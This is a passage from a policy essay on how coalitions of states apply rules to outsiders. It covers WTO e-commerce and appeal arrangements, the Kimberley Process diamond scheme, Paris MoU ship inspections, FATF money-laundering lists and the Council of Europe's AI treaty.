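A group of WTO members finished an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024 and asked twice, in February and December 2025, to add it to the WTO's rulebook. Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* (2026) reports that other members blocked it both times. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), issued by the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments, puts their share of global trade at about 70 per cent.

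The text is in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Its rules are modest. Governments must generally accept electronic signatures and contracts as legally valid and let traders submit customs forms electronically, but under many other provisions they need only "endeavour" to act. It takes effect after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so the EU and 18 others would be enough.

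The agreement creates no obligations or rights for WTO members that have not accepted it, and under its terms the participants keep all their existing WTO duties. Any WTO member can join automatically by depositing an acceptance, which the dolphin treaty did not allow, although an existing party can refuse to apply the agreement to a particular newcomer. Members that stay out have a right to observe the committee that runs the agreement.

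The agreement is outside the WTO's rulebook, but the WTO's secretariat will serve it and the director-general will hold the acceptances. An annex copies the WTO's procedure for disputes, with the participants' own committee in place of the WTO's. The annex lapses if the WTO's full membership agrees to adopt the agreement. A government that objects to the whole process may see this as using the WTO's staff and procedures without its members' consent.

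China, the EU, Benin, Burkina Faso, The Gambia and Laos took part. The United States did not, although it had pressed for the negotiations in 2017. Kanth, a journalist who reported from Yaoundé, attributes its absence partly to American objections to the security and personal-data exceptions. A few days later, after Brazil and Turkey had blocked the renewal of a 28-year-old ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, the United States and 22 other countries, including Britain, Japan and Mexico, agreed to keep the ban among themselves (Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026)).

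Supporters of binding partnerships can take some encouragement from Yaoundé, where a large group acted without the United States and despite a veto. But a group can more easily go ahead with rules on electronic signatures, which place little burden on outsiders, than with a rule that bans outsiders' goods.

### Appeals without the Appellate Body

All these legal limits depend on enforcement. When the tuna rulings became final in January 2019, the American ambassador complained that the case had taken more than a decade. The Associated Press (2019) noted that the American government was at the time blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, which had just ruled in its favour. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because nobody can decide the appeal.

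Some members have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It began in 2020 and did not need the consent of the full membership because an existing WTO provision lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration. Participants promise in advance that three arbitrators from a standing pool will hear any appeal of a panel ruling in a dispute between them, and that the arbitrators' decision will be final. The e-commerce agreement draws on the same pool. Hardwick reports that Paraguay, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and Vietnam joined in 2025, and that the arrangement now covers most of world trade without the United States.

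The promise applies only between participants. If Mexico brought the tuna case against the United States today and won before a panel, the United States could appeal to a court with no judges, and Mexico would have no ruling to enforce. If Mexico brought the same case against the EU, which is a participant, arbitrators would decide the appeal, and Mexico could seek permission to retaliate if the EU ignored a ruling against it. Middle powers that have joined the arrangement would therefore have to take more care over the legality of a partnership's trade bans than the United States would over its own.

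## The Kimberley Process: a certificate that shuts outsiders out of the diamond trade

Since 2003, members of the Kimberley Process, named after the South African city where it began, have refused to trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the group, with the WTO's formal permission. In the 1990s, rebels in Sierra Leone, Angola and Liberia paid for their wars with diamonds, and southern African governments wanted to stop this trade in "conflict diamonds" without ruining the legitimate industry. More than 30 governments and the European Community were involved when the scheme started, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for ‘Kimberley Process’* (2003). It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counted as one participant, according to Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and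 credibility* (2026). The group is no longer small, probably in large part because of its ban on trade with outsiders.

### From the riverbed to the importer

Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds a diamond in a riverbed and sells it to a dealer, who sells it to an exporter. Sierra Leone has to run its own controls over this chain to keep rebel diamonds out. The exporter takes a parcel of stones to a government office, which seals it in a tamper-resistant container and issues a Kimberley certificate. The Kimberley Process' *Kimberly Process certification* (2017) defines the certificate as a forgery-resistant document that identifies a shipment as complying with the scheme. When the parcel reaches Antwerp, a Belgian office verifies the certificate before letting the stones in.

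According to AWDC's *The Kimberley Process*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond trade body, participants may trade rough diamonds only with other participants. Particle News' *India to chair UN-backed Kimberley Process from January 1, 2026* (2025) puts their share of the world's rough diamond trade at over 99 per cent. A diamond-producing country that stays out therefore has almost no legal buyers. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer legal buyers and more reason to join. The drug inspectors' network, by contrast, grew because joining it created no obligations.

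The certificate has several gaps. It covers a parcel rather than individual stones, and a trading centre that mixes stones from several countries can label them "mixed origin" without naming the countries. Controls end once a factory cuts or polishes the stone. The scheme is also weak at the start of the supply chain, because it relies on each government to vouch for every stone that leaves its territory. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*, a critique by the Belgian research group IPIS and several campaign groups, points out that diamond companies do not have to undergo independent audits. Even an honest government office may therefore base a certificate on what an exporter told it.

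### How a recommendation becomes a ban

The Kimberley Process is a set of recommendations, not a treaty. In the scheme's text, which EU law reproduces as *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the participants "recommend" its provisions, and each "should ensure" that a certificate accompanies every export. National laws make these recommendations binding. The EU did so in a December 2002 regulation that copied out the whole text, whereas Australia's drug law refers to the inspectors' guide by name without copying it out.

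In the United States, the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 authorises the president to ban imports and exports of rough diamonds that have not passed through the scheme. Congress made the Act apply only while the president certifies that either a WTO waiver or a UN Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures to keep the peace, is in effect. President George W. Bush described this unusual condition in a letter reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003). An American importer's duty to have a Kimberley certificate therefore depends on a decision by a global body.

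### The UN's support and the WTO's waiver

The scheme was meant to add to the Security Council's existing sanctions on diamonds from Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, as Price (2015) explains in *The Kimberley Process*. In January 2003 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1459, which "strongly supports" the scheme and urges every UN member to take part, but does not order anyone to join or to stop trading with outsiders. The General Assembly also supports the scheme, and adopted its latest resolution, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2026), without a vote in April. The UN's backing makes it hard to dismiss the scheme as a private club, but gives the participants no new legal power over anyone else.

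A ban on trade with WTO members outside the scheme could break WTO law. Eleven countries therefore asked for a waiver to give their diamond laws legal certainty. Rediff's *WTO waiver for Kimberly norm on diamond trade* (2003) lists them as Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The WTO's General Council granted the waiver on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to the start of the year.

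The waiver suspends three GATT rules: most-favoured-nation treatment, the prohibition on import and export bans, and the requirement to apply such restrictions to all countries alike. It covers only measures that follow the scheme and are necessary to stop trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. Any other WTO member can use the waiver by notifying the organisation. Unlike the 1952 coal and steel waiver, which let six countries favour one another, this one lets a group ban trade in rough diamonds with outsiders.

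The EU was not among the eleven, and some governments and trade lawyers thought the waiver unnecessary. GATT already has exceptions for measures that protect human life and for those that protect a country's essential security or carry out its duties under the UN Charter. They argued that asking for a waiver implied that the ban would otherwise be illegal, and that governments need the WTO's permission to stop buying from warlords. The objection has some merit, but resolution 1459 created no duty under the Charter that a country could cite. Without the waiver, participants would also have had to explain why it was necessary to ban diamonds from a peaceful country that had simply not joined.

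The waiver has to be renewed, however. The first ran to the end of 2006, and later ones ran to 2012, 2018 and 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a request for another extension on the General Council's agenda in December 2024 but does not record the outcome. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a government with a grievance about diamonds can threaten to hold up a renewal.

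### What the ban has achieved

IPIS and its co-authors note that conflict diamonds now allegedly make up less than 1 per cent of the world trade. The scheme explains only part of this low share, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before it began, and the figure counts only diamonds that fund rebels. The ban may still have made it harder for later rebels to raise money this way, but nobody can observe whether it prevented any wars.

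The scheme took its firmest action against a member in 2004, when it removed the Republic of Congo for exporting far more diamonds than its mines could produce. It readmitted Congo in 2007, after the country improved its controls. Trade statistics had exposed the problem, and the loss of legal buyers gave the government a reason to fix it.

Embargoes on war zones have worked less well. Since 2003, the Kimberley Process has formally identified conflict diamonds in only two countries, Côte d'Ivoire in the second half of the 2000s and the Central African Republic in 2013, where the label stayed in force until 2024. IPIS and its co-authors say that participants stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries, while hundreds of thousands of carats still reached the world market. *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), by the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, whose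 campaign groups sit in on the scheme's meetings, argues that the embargo on the Central African Republic fed smuggling and violence because no strong measures accompanied it. A digger in an embargoed area still needs an income, and a smuggler who takes the stones across a border may be able to get a certificate there.

Participants check one another through annual reports and review visits. They submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, and the monitoring group told the 2026 plenary that it had finalised six review reports. At six a year, it would take ten years to review all 60 participants once. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

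### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

At the Marange diamond fields in eastern Zimbabwe, the government committed the violence. In late 2008 the Zimbabwean army drove thousands of small-scale miners off the fields. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people and then forced local residents to mine diamonds for them. A Kimberley review team visited in mid-2009 and recommended suspending Zimbabwe.

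Instead of suspending Zimbabwe, the participants agreed in November 2009 on a work plan that let it export Marange diamonds with a monitor's approval. Two years later they cleared exports from approved mines there. Zimbabwe's defenders could argue that the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels use to fight legitimate governments, and the army belonged to the government. They could also argue that Zimbabwe, if suspended, might have sold the stones outside the scheme. But the review team had found breaches of the scheme's minimum controls, which are grounds for action even if the stones are not conflict diamonds.

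Global Witness, the campaign group whose research had helped expose the trade in the 1990s, left the scheme in December 2011. It cited Marange, continuing exports from Côte d'Ivoire and the scheme's failure to act against Venezuela for breaking the rules. Other campaign groups stayed as observers, who can speak but not vote. Global Witness's departure reduced the scheme's credibility but did not affect market access, and its rules still allowed certified Marange diamonds into any participating country.

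### One veto is enough

Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* explains that all participants must approve any change to the definition of conflict diamonds. In 2018, campaign groups, industry and Canada proposed expanding it to cover systematic violence, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, but other governments resisted.

By 2025 the sides had shifted. African producers supported a wider definition of conflict diamonds that would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies. At the plenary in Dubai that November, the EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by governments, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). African delegates answered that a reference to "state actors" could violate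 their sovereignty. The chair counted 30 countries in favour, including every African one present. The campaign groups refused to blame one side and said vetoes had come from all sides.

Much of this was due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A definition that covered state violence might have applied to Russian diamonds, and Hans Merket of IPIS told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified those diamonds as conflict-free. The EU's refusal was consistent, but it did not block any Russian diamonds, and it left people in African mining areas with the narrower definition of 2003. In the EU's defence, participants change the definition so rarely that a partial reform might have delayed further change for another twenty years.

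The veto also affects routine business. The Dubai meeting could not choose a chair for 2026 after Israel had blocked Qatar's bid, and participants settled on India only just before Christmas. In New Delhi, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, they approved a budget, secretariat funding, a future chair and a plan for when there is no vice-chair. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that they did not agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds and that the industry would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take it up. EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026) reports that participants also blocked Ukraine's attempt to discuss diamond revenues that finance wars and, for the fourth year running, failed to agree on a closing communiqué.

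A small group of producers and buyers could probably have updated the definition years ago. But the Kimberley Process needed nearly every country that produces or trades diamonds to join for its ban to work, and it gave each of them a veto.

### The G7 acts on Russian diamonds

In 2025 Russia mined 31.5 million carats of diamonds worth $2.72 billion, about 32 per cent of world output by weight. Its rough diamonds still travel with valid Kimberley certificates. According to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Kimberley Process*, 2024), the EU banned Russian diamonds in coordination with the G7 after Russia repeatedly objected to discussing the war in Ukraine within the scheme. The G7's restrictions now cover non-industrial stones above half a carat.

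The smaller group has tried to close gaps left by the larger one. The American ban covers polished stones as well as rough ones. Since March 2025 the EU has gone beyond the scheme's rules by requiring Kimberley certificates for mixed rough diamonds to name every country of origin. The EU also planned to require evidence of where polished diamonds were mined, but in February 2025 it postponed this to January 2026. The United States had never publicly committed to the original date, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*. Antwerp's traders asked for uniform enforcement across the G7, because strict checks in Belgium mainly move business elsewhere if other members are lenient.

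The WTO waiver covers trade with non-participants. Russia is a participant, so the waiver does not help the G7 here. If Russia brought a case, G7 members would probably have to rely on GATT's exception for essential security.

Russia's delegate told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that "a narrow group of countries" was putting unprecedented pressure on the scheme, according to Africanews' *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts to eliminate blood diamonds trade* (2024). African producers had a more sympathetic complaint. The G7 first planned to send rough diamonds through Antwerp for checks, and in 2024 the presidents of Angola, Botswana and Namibia objected that this would burden their exports. Although the checks were aimed at Russian diamonds, these countries would have had to prove the origin of their stones under rules on which they had no vote. The G7 later announced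 plans for a second checkpoint in Botswana, which would let the country export its stones without sending them through Antwerp but give its government no vote on the rules.

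## Ship inspections and money-laundering lists: two ways of enforcing rules on outsiders

The Kimberley Process left diamond-producing countries little choice but to join. Two other groups put pressure on countries without making them members. Port officials in Europe and Canada detain unsafe foreign ships, mostly under conventions that global bodies wrote. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, wrote its own rules against money laundering and publishes the names of countries that don't meet them.

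### Why ports inspect other countries' ships

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country must certify that the ship is safe. Owners can choose among many flags, and some registries have little reason to be strict because they earn fees from ships that never visit the country. When a ship enters a foreign port, the port state also has the authority to inspect it. But a single strict port would lose traffic to its neighbours, so the neighbours need to inspect in much the same way.

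Maritime authorities agreed to do this in the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, known as the Paris MoU. According to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, the agreement replaced one signed in The Hague in 1978 and now has 27 active members, which cover most of coastal Europe plus Canada. The group suspended Russia in May 2022 but still inspects Russian ships.

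The Memorandum is an agreement between authorities and, like the drug inspectors' guide, needs national law to give it force. The British government's *Draft MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) accompanies new regulations that implement the Memorandum. The 22 members that belong to the EU follow an EU directive. In May 2026 the group's committee worked on aligning its latest amendments with a revised version of that directive, which takes effect on 6 July 2027 (Paris MoU (2026)).

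Inspectors check ships against the Memorandum's "relevant instruments". The main ones are the conventions on safety at sea (SOLAS) and pollution (MARPOL), both negotiated by states through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Maritime Labour Convention of 2006. An older official text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1996), lets each authority apply only conventions that are in force and that its own state has joined.

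Most flag states have ratified the main conventions, so an inspector usually holds a ship to rules that its own government has accepted. But the conventions also require port states to give no more favourable treatment to ships from countries that have not ratified them, because owners could otherwise escape the rules by changing flag. Those ships must comply as a condition of entering the port.

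The global bodies support the arrangement. The IMO and the ILO attend the group's meetings as observers, and the IMO receives the group's inspection results each year. The IMO publishes its own procedures for port inspections, and a revised version took effect in January 2026, according to Maritime Cyprus' *IMO* (2026).

### How a ship ends up detained or banned

A shared database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type and age, the records of its flag, manager and certifying company, and its own history of defects and detentions. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five or six months, a standard one every ten to twelve months and a low-risk one every two to three years. Members promise to inspect every "Priority I" ship that calls at their ports. A ship is Priority I if its inspection is overdue or if something, such as a collision, has given special cause for concern.

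The inspector first checks the ship's certificates and general condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. The crew may have until the next port to fix a minor defect. If the ship is clearly dangerous to the crew or the sea, the inspector detains it until the owner repairs it. If the port lacks the equipment for the repairs, the authority can let the ship sail to a named repair yard.

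Members ban a ship from all their ports if it leaves detention without permission or never arrives at the repair yard. They also ban a ship that inspectors detain repeatedly, if its flag has a poor record. A first ban lasts at least three months. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 45 bans between 2023 and 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to reach the yard and one for leaving port during a detention.

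In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections and found defects in about 60 per cent of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 per cent of inspections, up from 4.03 per cent the year before. They also banned 19 ships. The largest group of defects involved fire safety. General cargo ships had a detention rate of 6.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for container ships.

The Paris MoU could not trace the rising detention rate to any one kind of defect, but regards it as a possible sign of falling standards. Inspectors concentrate on risky ships, so the rate probably overstates how common substandard ships are in European waters. Better targeting could also explain part of the increase.

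### White, grey and black flags

The group also ranks flags by their detentions over three years, using a published formula. The committee treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as the yardstick and allows a margin for chance. For a flag with *N* inspections, the two limits are:

*N* × 0.07 ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit generally goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. A flag needs at least 30 inspections to be listed. Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, had 372 inspections. Seven per cent of 372 is 26, and the limits are about 17 and 35 detentions. Its ships were detained 42 times, so it is on the black list.

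The margin matters most for small fleets. Panama is on the white list with 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, a rate of 5.9 per cent. India has a lower rate, 2.2 per cent, but is on the grey list because one detention in 45 inspections is only weak evidence of a good fleet. This is statistically sound but slightly disadvantages India, since only ships from white-list flags can qualify as low-risk and have the longest gaps between inspections.

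The latest lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. Cameroon is at the bottom, with detentions in almost a third of inspections. China and the United States are on the white list, while Latvia and Lithuania, both members of the group, are on the grey one. That makes it hard to argue that the members designed the lists to protect their own fleets, although no member is on the black list.

Many flag states hire private companies to inspect and certify their ships, and the Paris MoU ranks these companies too. Over three years, it linked DNV, based in Norway, to 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping to 11 in 273. A lax certifier may please its clients, but the Paris MoU records its name each time a ship it passed fails an inspection. Any partnership that relied on outside certifiers could track and rank them in the same way.

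### Do the inspections make shipping safer?

A detained ship must be repaired before it sails, which is a direct benefit. It is harder to show that the system prevents accidents. The Tokyo MoU, a sister group in Asia and the Pacific, made 35,546 inspections in 2025. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* argues that a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove that inspections work.

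The comparison does not prove this, because it sets two regional trends side by side without a similar group of ships that were not inspected. Newer ships and better navigation equipment would reduce both accidents and detentions even if inspections achieved nothing. A stronger study would follow similar ships, only some of which happened to be inspected, and compare their later defects and accidents.

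Port inspections also miss substandard ships that, the Paris MoU warns, may pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port. Other ships carry fraudulent registrations and certificates, and the trade magazine Maritime Professional reports that the group's committee is writing guidance on handling them. The group shares information with the US Coast Guard and eight other regional agreements, from West Africa to Latin America, to leave such ships fewer places to go.

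### How a country gets onto the FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland and Australia. It now has about forty members. Under its "Recommendations", governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and confiscate criminals' money. Although the Recommendations are not a treaty, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

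Each country is reviewed by its peers (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). At least six months before the visit, the FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country. A team of about five experts in law, finance and policing reads the country's rules and then spends about ten working days there. The FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks later. The country can comment on drafts and dispute ratings, but the members decide the final text at their plenary meeting.

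A new round of reviews began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. It gives more weight to whether a country's system works in practice, because a government can pass every law the FATF asks for without prosecuting anyone.

The plenary updates two public lists in February, June and October. A country on the "grey list" has serious weaknesses but has committed to an action plan with deadlines (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). To leave the list, it must complete the plan and pass an on-site visit. The "black list" is for countries that have grave weaknesses and either have made too little progress or will not cooperate.

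FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, included 22 countries and territories on the grey list. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18. Cameroon and Vietnam are on both this list and the shipping black list. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026), says that the deadlines in Vietnam's plan expired in May 2025 and that the FATF will consider further steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027.

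North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on the FATF's black list. The FATF calls on all countries to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### Why banks make a non-binding list costly

The grey list carries no penalty, and the FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to the countries on it. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) acknowledges this but still encourages financial firms to take the list into account when they assess risk. The US Treasury likewise told American institutions in October to consider the FATF's position. A bank that ignores the list after such a notice may have trouble justifying that decision if something goes wrong.

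Nepal is on the grey list. A bank there usually sends dollars abroad for its customers through an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent bank. The correspondent may earn little from the account and risks a heavy fine if criminal money passes through it. Because of the listing, it may ask more questions about each payment, raise its fees or close the account. Closing accounts to avoid the cost of checking them is called de-risking.

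Lagarda and Verastegui add that many banks' automated compliance systems use country-risk ratings that the banks typically update only when the FATF publishes its lists. When the FATF lists a country, thousands of payments may therefore face new checks at once, even if the country's problems were already well known.

For most countries on the grey list, the main penalty is the banks' caution, though governments could go further. The Philippine research group IBON notes in *PH exits FATF grey list* that the FATF cannot impose sanctions but its members can, and that in an extreme case these could include tariffs or asset freezes.

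### How much money a listed country loses

The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when a country joined the grey list, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that would be a fall of about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

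The main difficulty is separating the effect of the list from the effects of everything else that moves capital, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, including many variations on the same few dozen. They chose which to use with a method called double-selection lasso, which works in three steps.

1. A lasso regression, which penalises every extra variable and so drops those that add little, picks the variables that best predict capital inflows.
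2. A second lasso picks the variables that best predict whether a country is on the grey list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of grey-listing on inflows, with both sets of variables as controls.

The second step catches variables that are only modestly linked to inflows but strongly linked to listing, because omitting them could distort the result. The final sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list.

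The estimate has several weaknesses. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a grey-listing. The size of the fall also depends on the length of the period studied around the announcement. It was 8.2 per cent with four quarters on either side, but 4.8 per cent with one. Finally, the estimate cannot control for factors that nobody measured. The FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and a corruption scandal, for instance, could drive away investors and attract the FATF's attention at the same time.

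Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect using similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A second test, which checked for a sudden change when the list was published, showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Investors often react while the review is still under way, so this second drop reflects only the extra effect of the formal listing.

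Other researchers doubt that there is a general effect. A 2019 study by Morse found a fall of about 15 per cent in bank inflows, but only ten of its 39 countries had been on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, added the other listed countries from the same period, and the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment.

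Listing seems most likely to cause a moderate loss for some countries, and 7.6 per cent is probably too high for a typical one. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest falls in emerging economies and those more open to trade and foreign capital. A government that fears a loss that large may still hurry through reforms, so the list can have influence even if investors react less than ministers expect. None of these estimates shows whether listing reduces money laundering. Some payments may move to informal dealers or cryptocurrency, where the authorities see less.

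### How the UN and the IMF came to endorse the rules

In 2000 the FATF began to name "non-cooperative countries and territories", and within two years it had named 23, most of which had no part in writing its rules. Nearly every country belongs to the IMF, and many of its members disliked the idea of it helping a small group of countries to shame them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, governments wanted a common standard against terrorist financing quickly, and the FATF soon had one ready. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to assess countries against the Recommendations on a trial basis, on condition that the FATF start no new round of naming during the trial. The arrangement became permanent in 2004, and the IMF still carries out some of the assessments.

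The UN Security Council followed in 2005 with resolution 1617, which "strongly urges" all UN members to implement the FATF's standards. The Council had given the diamond scheme similar support two years earlier. The resolution did not make the Recommendations legally binding, but the FATF could now point to the Council and the IMF when accused of imposing a rich countries' standard. In 2009 the G20 asked the FATF to name high-risk countries again, and the present lists followed.

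The endorsement improved the FATF's standing, but most of the countries that accepted its rules in the IMF had not helped write them.

### Complaints and reforms

Listed countries have long objected that they had little say. They could dispute the facts in their own reports, but FATF members set the standard and judged whether countries met it. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never a G7 country. Many of the places on the current list, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, are poor and have few officials available to work on an action plan.

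Charities and poor customers had a different complaint. They were losing bank accounts over risks they had not created. In its rule on non-profit organisations, the FATF once described them as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. Some banks closed the accounts of charities that worked in war zones, or held up their transfers. Migrants who sent small sums home could also lose service, because banks spent more on checking the payments than they earned from them. The FATF acknowledged these effects in 2021, when it began reviewing the unintended consequences of its standards.

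The FATF has since changed several rules. Governments should now identify which charities are at risk and avoid burdening the rest. In June 2026 its plenary rewrote the recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that sanctions do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid (FATF 2026). This matches exemptions that the Security Council had already adopted. The FATF has also revised its guidance to encourage banks to serve poor customers, and has admitted a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies as an observer. Since 2024 it has prioritised reviews of richer countries and larger financial centres, and has given the least developed countries more time before it considers listing them.

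Outsiders have gained a limited voice in the FATF. It invites some countries that belong only to its regional bodies to attend its meetings as guests, and in October 2025 Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya in this role, according to FATF (2025). Kenya has been able to attend even though it is on the FATF's grey list. In June 2026 a new Global Strategy Group brought together the heads of the regional bodies for the first time. But guests are not members, and the new group only gives advice. The changes to the rules on aid and charities are more substantial, though a bank may still find it cheaper to close a charity's account than to study the new guidance.

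### Borrowed rules and home-made rules

A flag state that objects to the detention of one of its ships has usually ratified the convention being enforced, so it can dispute the inspector's findings but can hardly claim that the rule was imposed from outside. When the FATF started naming countries, it could not argue that they had already agreed to its rules. It put pressure on outsiders first, then won global endorsement, and only recently let some of them into its meetings. This order was possible because its founders included most of the world's main financial centres, which few countries could do without. A handful of middle powers would have much less time to win support before outsiders turned elsewhere.

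Relying on international conventions limits what port authorities can do. They can enforce a convention only once enough states have agreed on it, and if the IMO sets a weak standard for fire doors, European inspectors have to accept doors that meet it. Where no global text exists, a partnership has to write its own rules, as the FATF did. A group that certified countries for AI safety would have to do the same.

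The penalties also fall on different people. An inspector detains a particular ship, and the owner who neglected it pays for the delay. A well-kept ship under a black-list flag faces more inspections but can still trade. The grey list marks a whole country, so the failures of Nepal's police and courts hurt even a careful Nepali bank and its customers. A detained ship can leave as soon as its repairs pass inspection, but Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of their lost inflows after they leave the grey list. Banks close correspondent accounts quickly but are slow to reopen them, and the FATF cannot force them to.

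## What governments have signed on AI safety without the United States and China

Port inspectors enforce conventions that most flag states have ratified, but no equivalent for AI is in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. Two declarations followed in the autumn of 2026, one begun by Norway and Finland and the other by France. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but was not among the signatories when either declaration appeared. China signed none of the three.

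### The Framework Convention on AI

Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico, took part in negotiating the treaty, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The first countries signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles are broad, and most articles only require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures that serve them. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party may rely on laws it already has, or on guidance with no legal force. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations.

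A few duties are more specific. If a welfare office in a member country uses an AI system to decide who receives disability benefit, the country must make sure that the office documents the system and that rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Each party must also have a process for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, including testing them before first use "where appropriate". It must consider whether to ban some uses, and it must give an independent body the powers and money to oversee compliance.

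The treaty covers this kind of case much better than the dangers of the most capable models. It mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous hacking skills and try it out internally without most of the treaty applying. The parties would still have to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

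**Private companies.** The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". This duty is binding, but under the explanatory report, voluntary measures can satisfy it. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its own AI law, and Ukraine has chosen other measures, so a company could have a legal duty in Norway but only a voluntary code to follow in Ukraine.

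The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out. Those security activities must still comply with international human rights law, and ordinary policing stays within the treaty, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates the security clause by calling it a "blanket exemption". But the treaty adds nothing to the existing human rights duties that apply to security work, and governments are likely to class some of the most dangerous uses of AI as security matters.

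Enforcement is light. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, which the parties otherwise resolve by negotiation. The treaty has no court or fines, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

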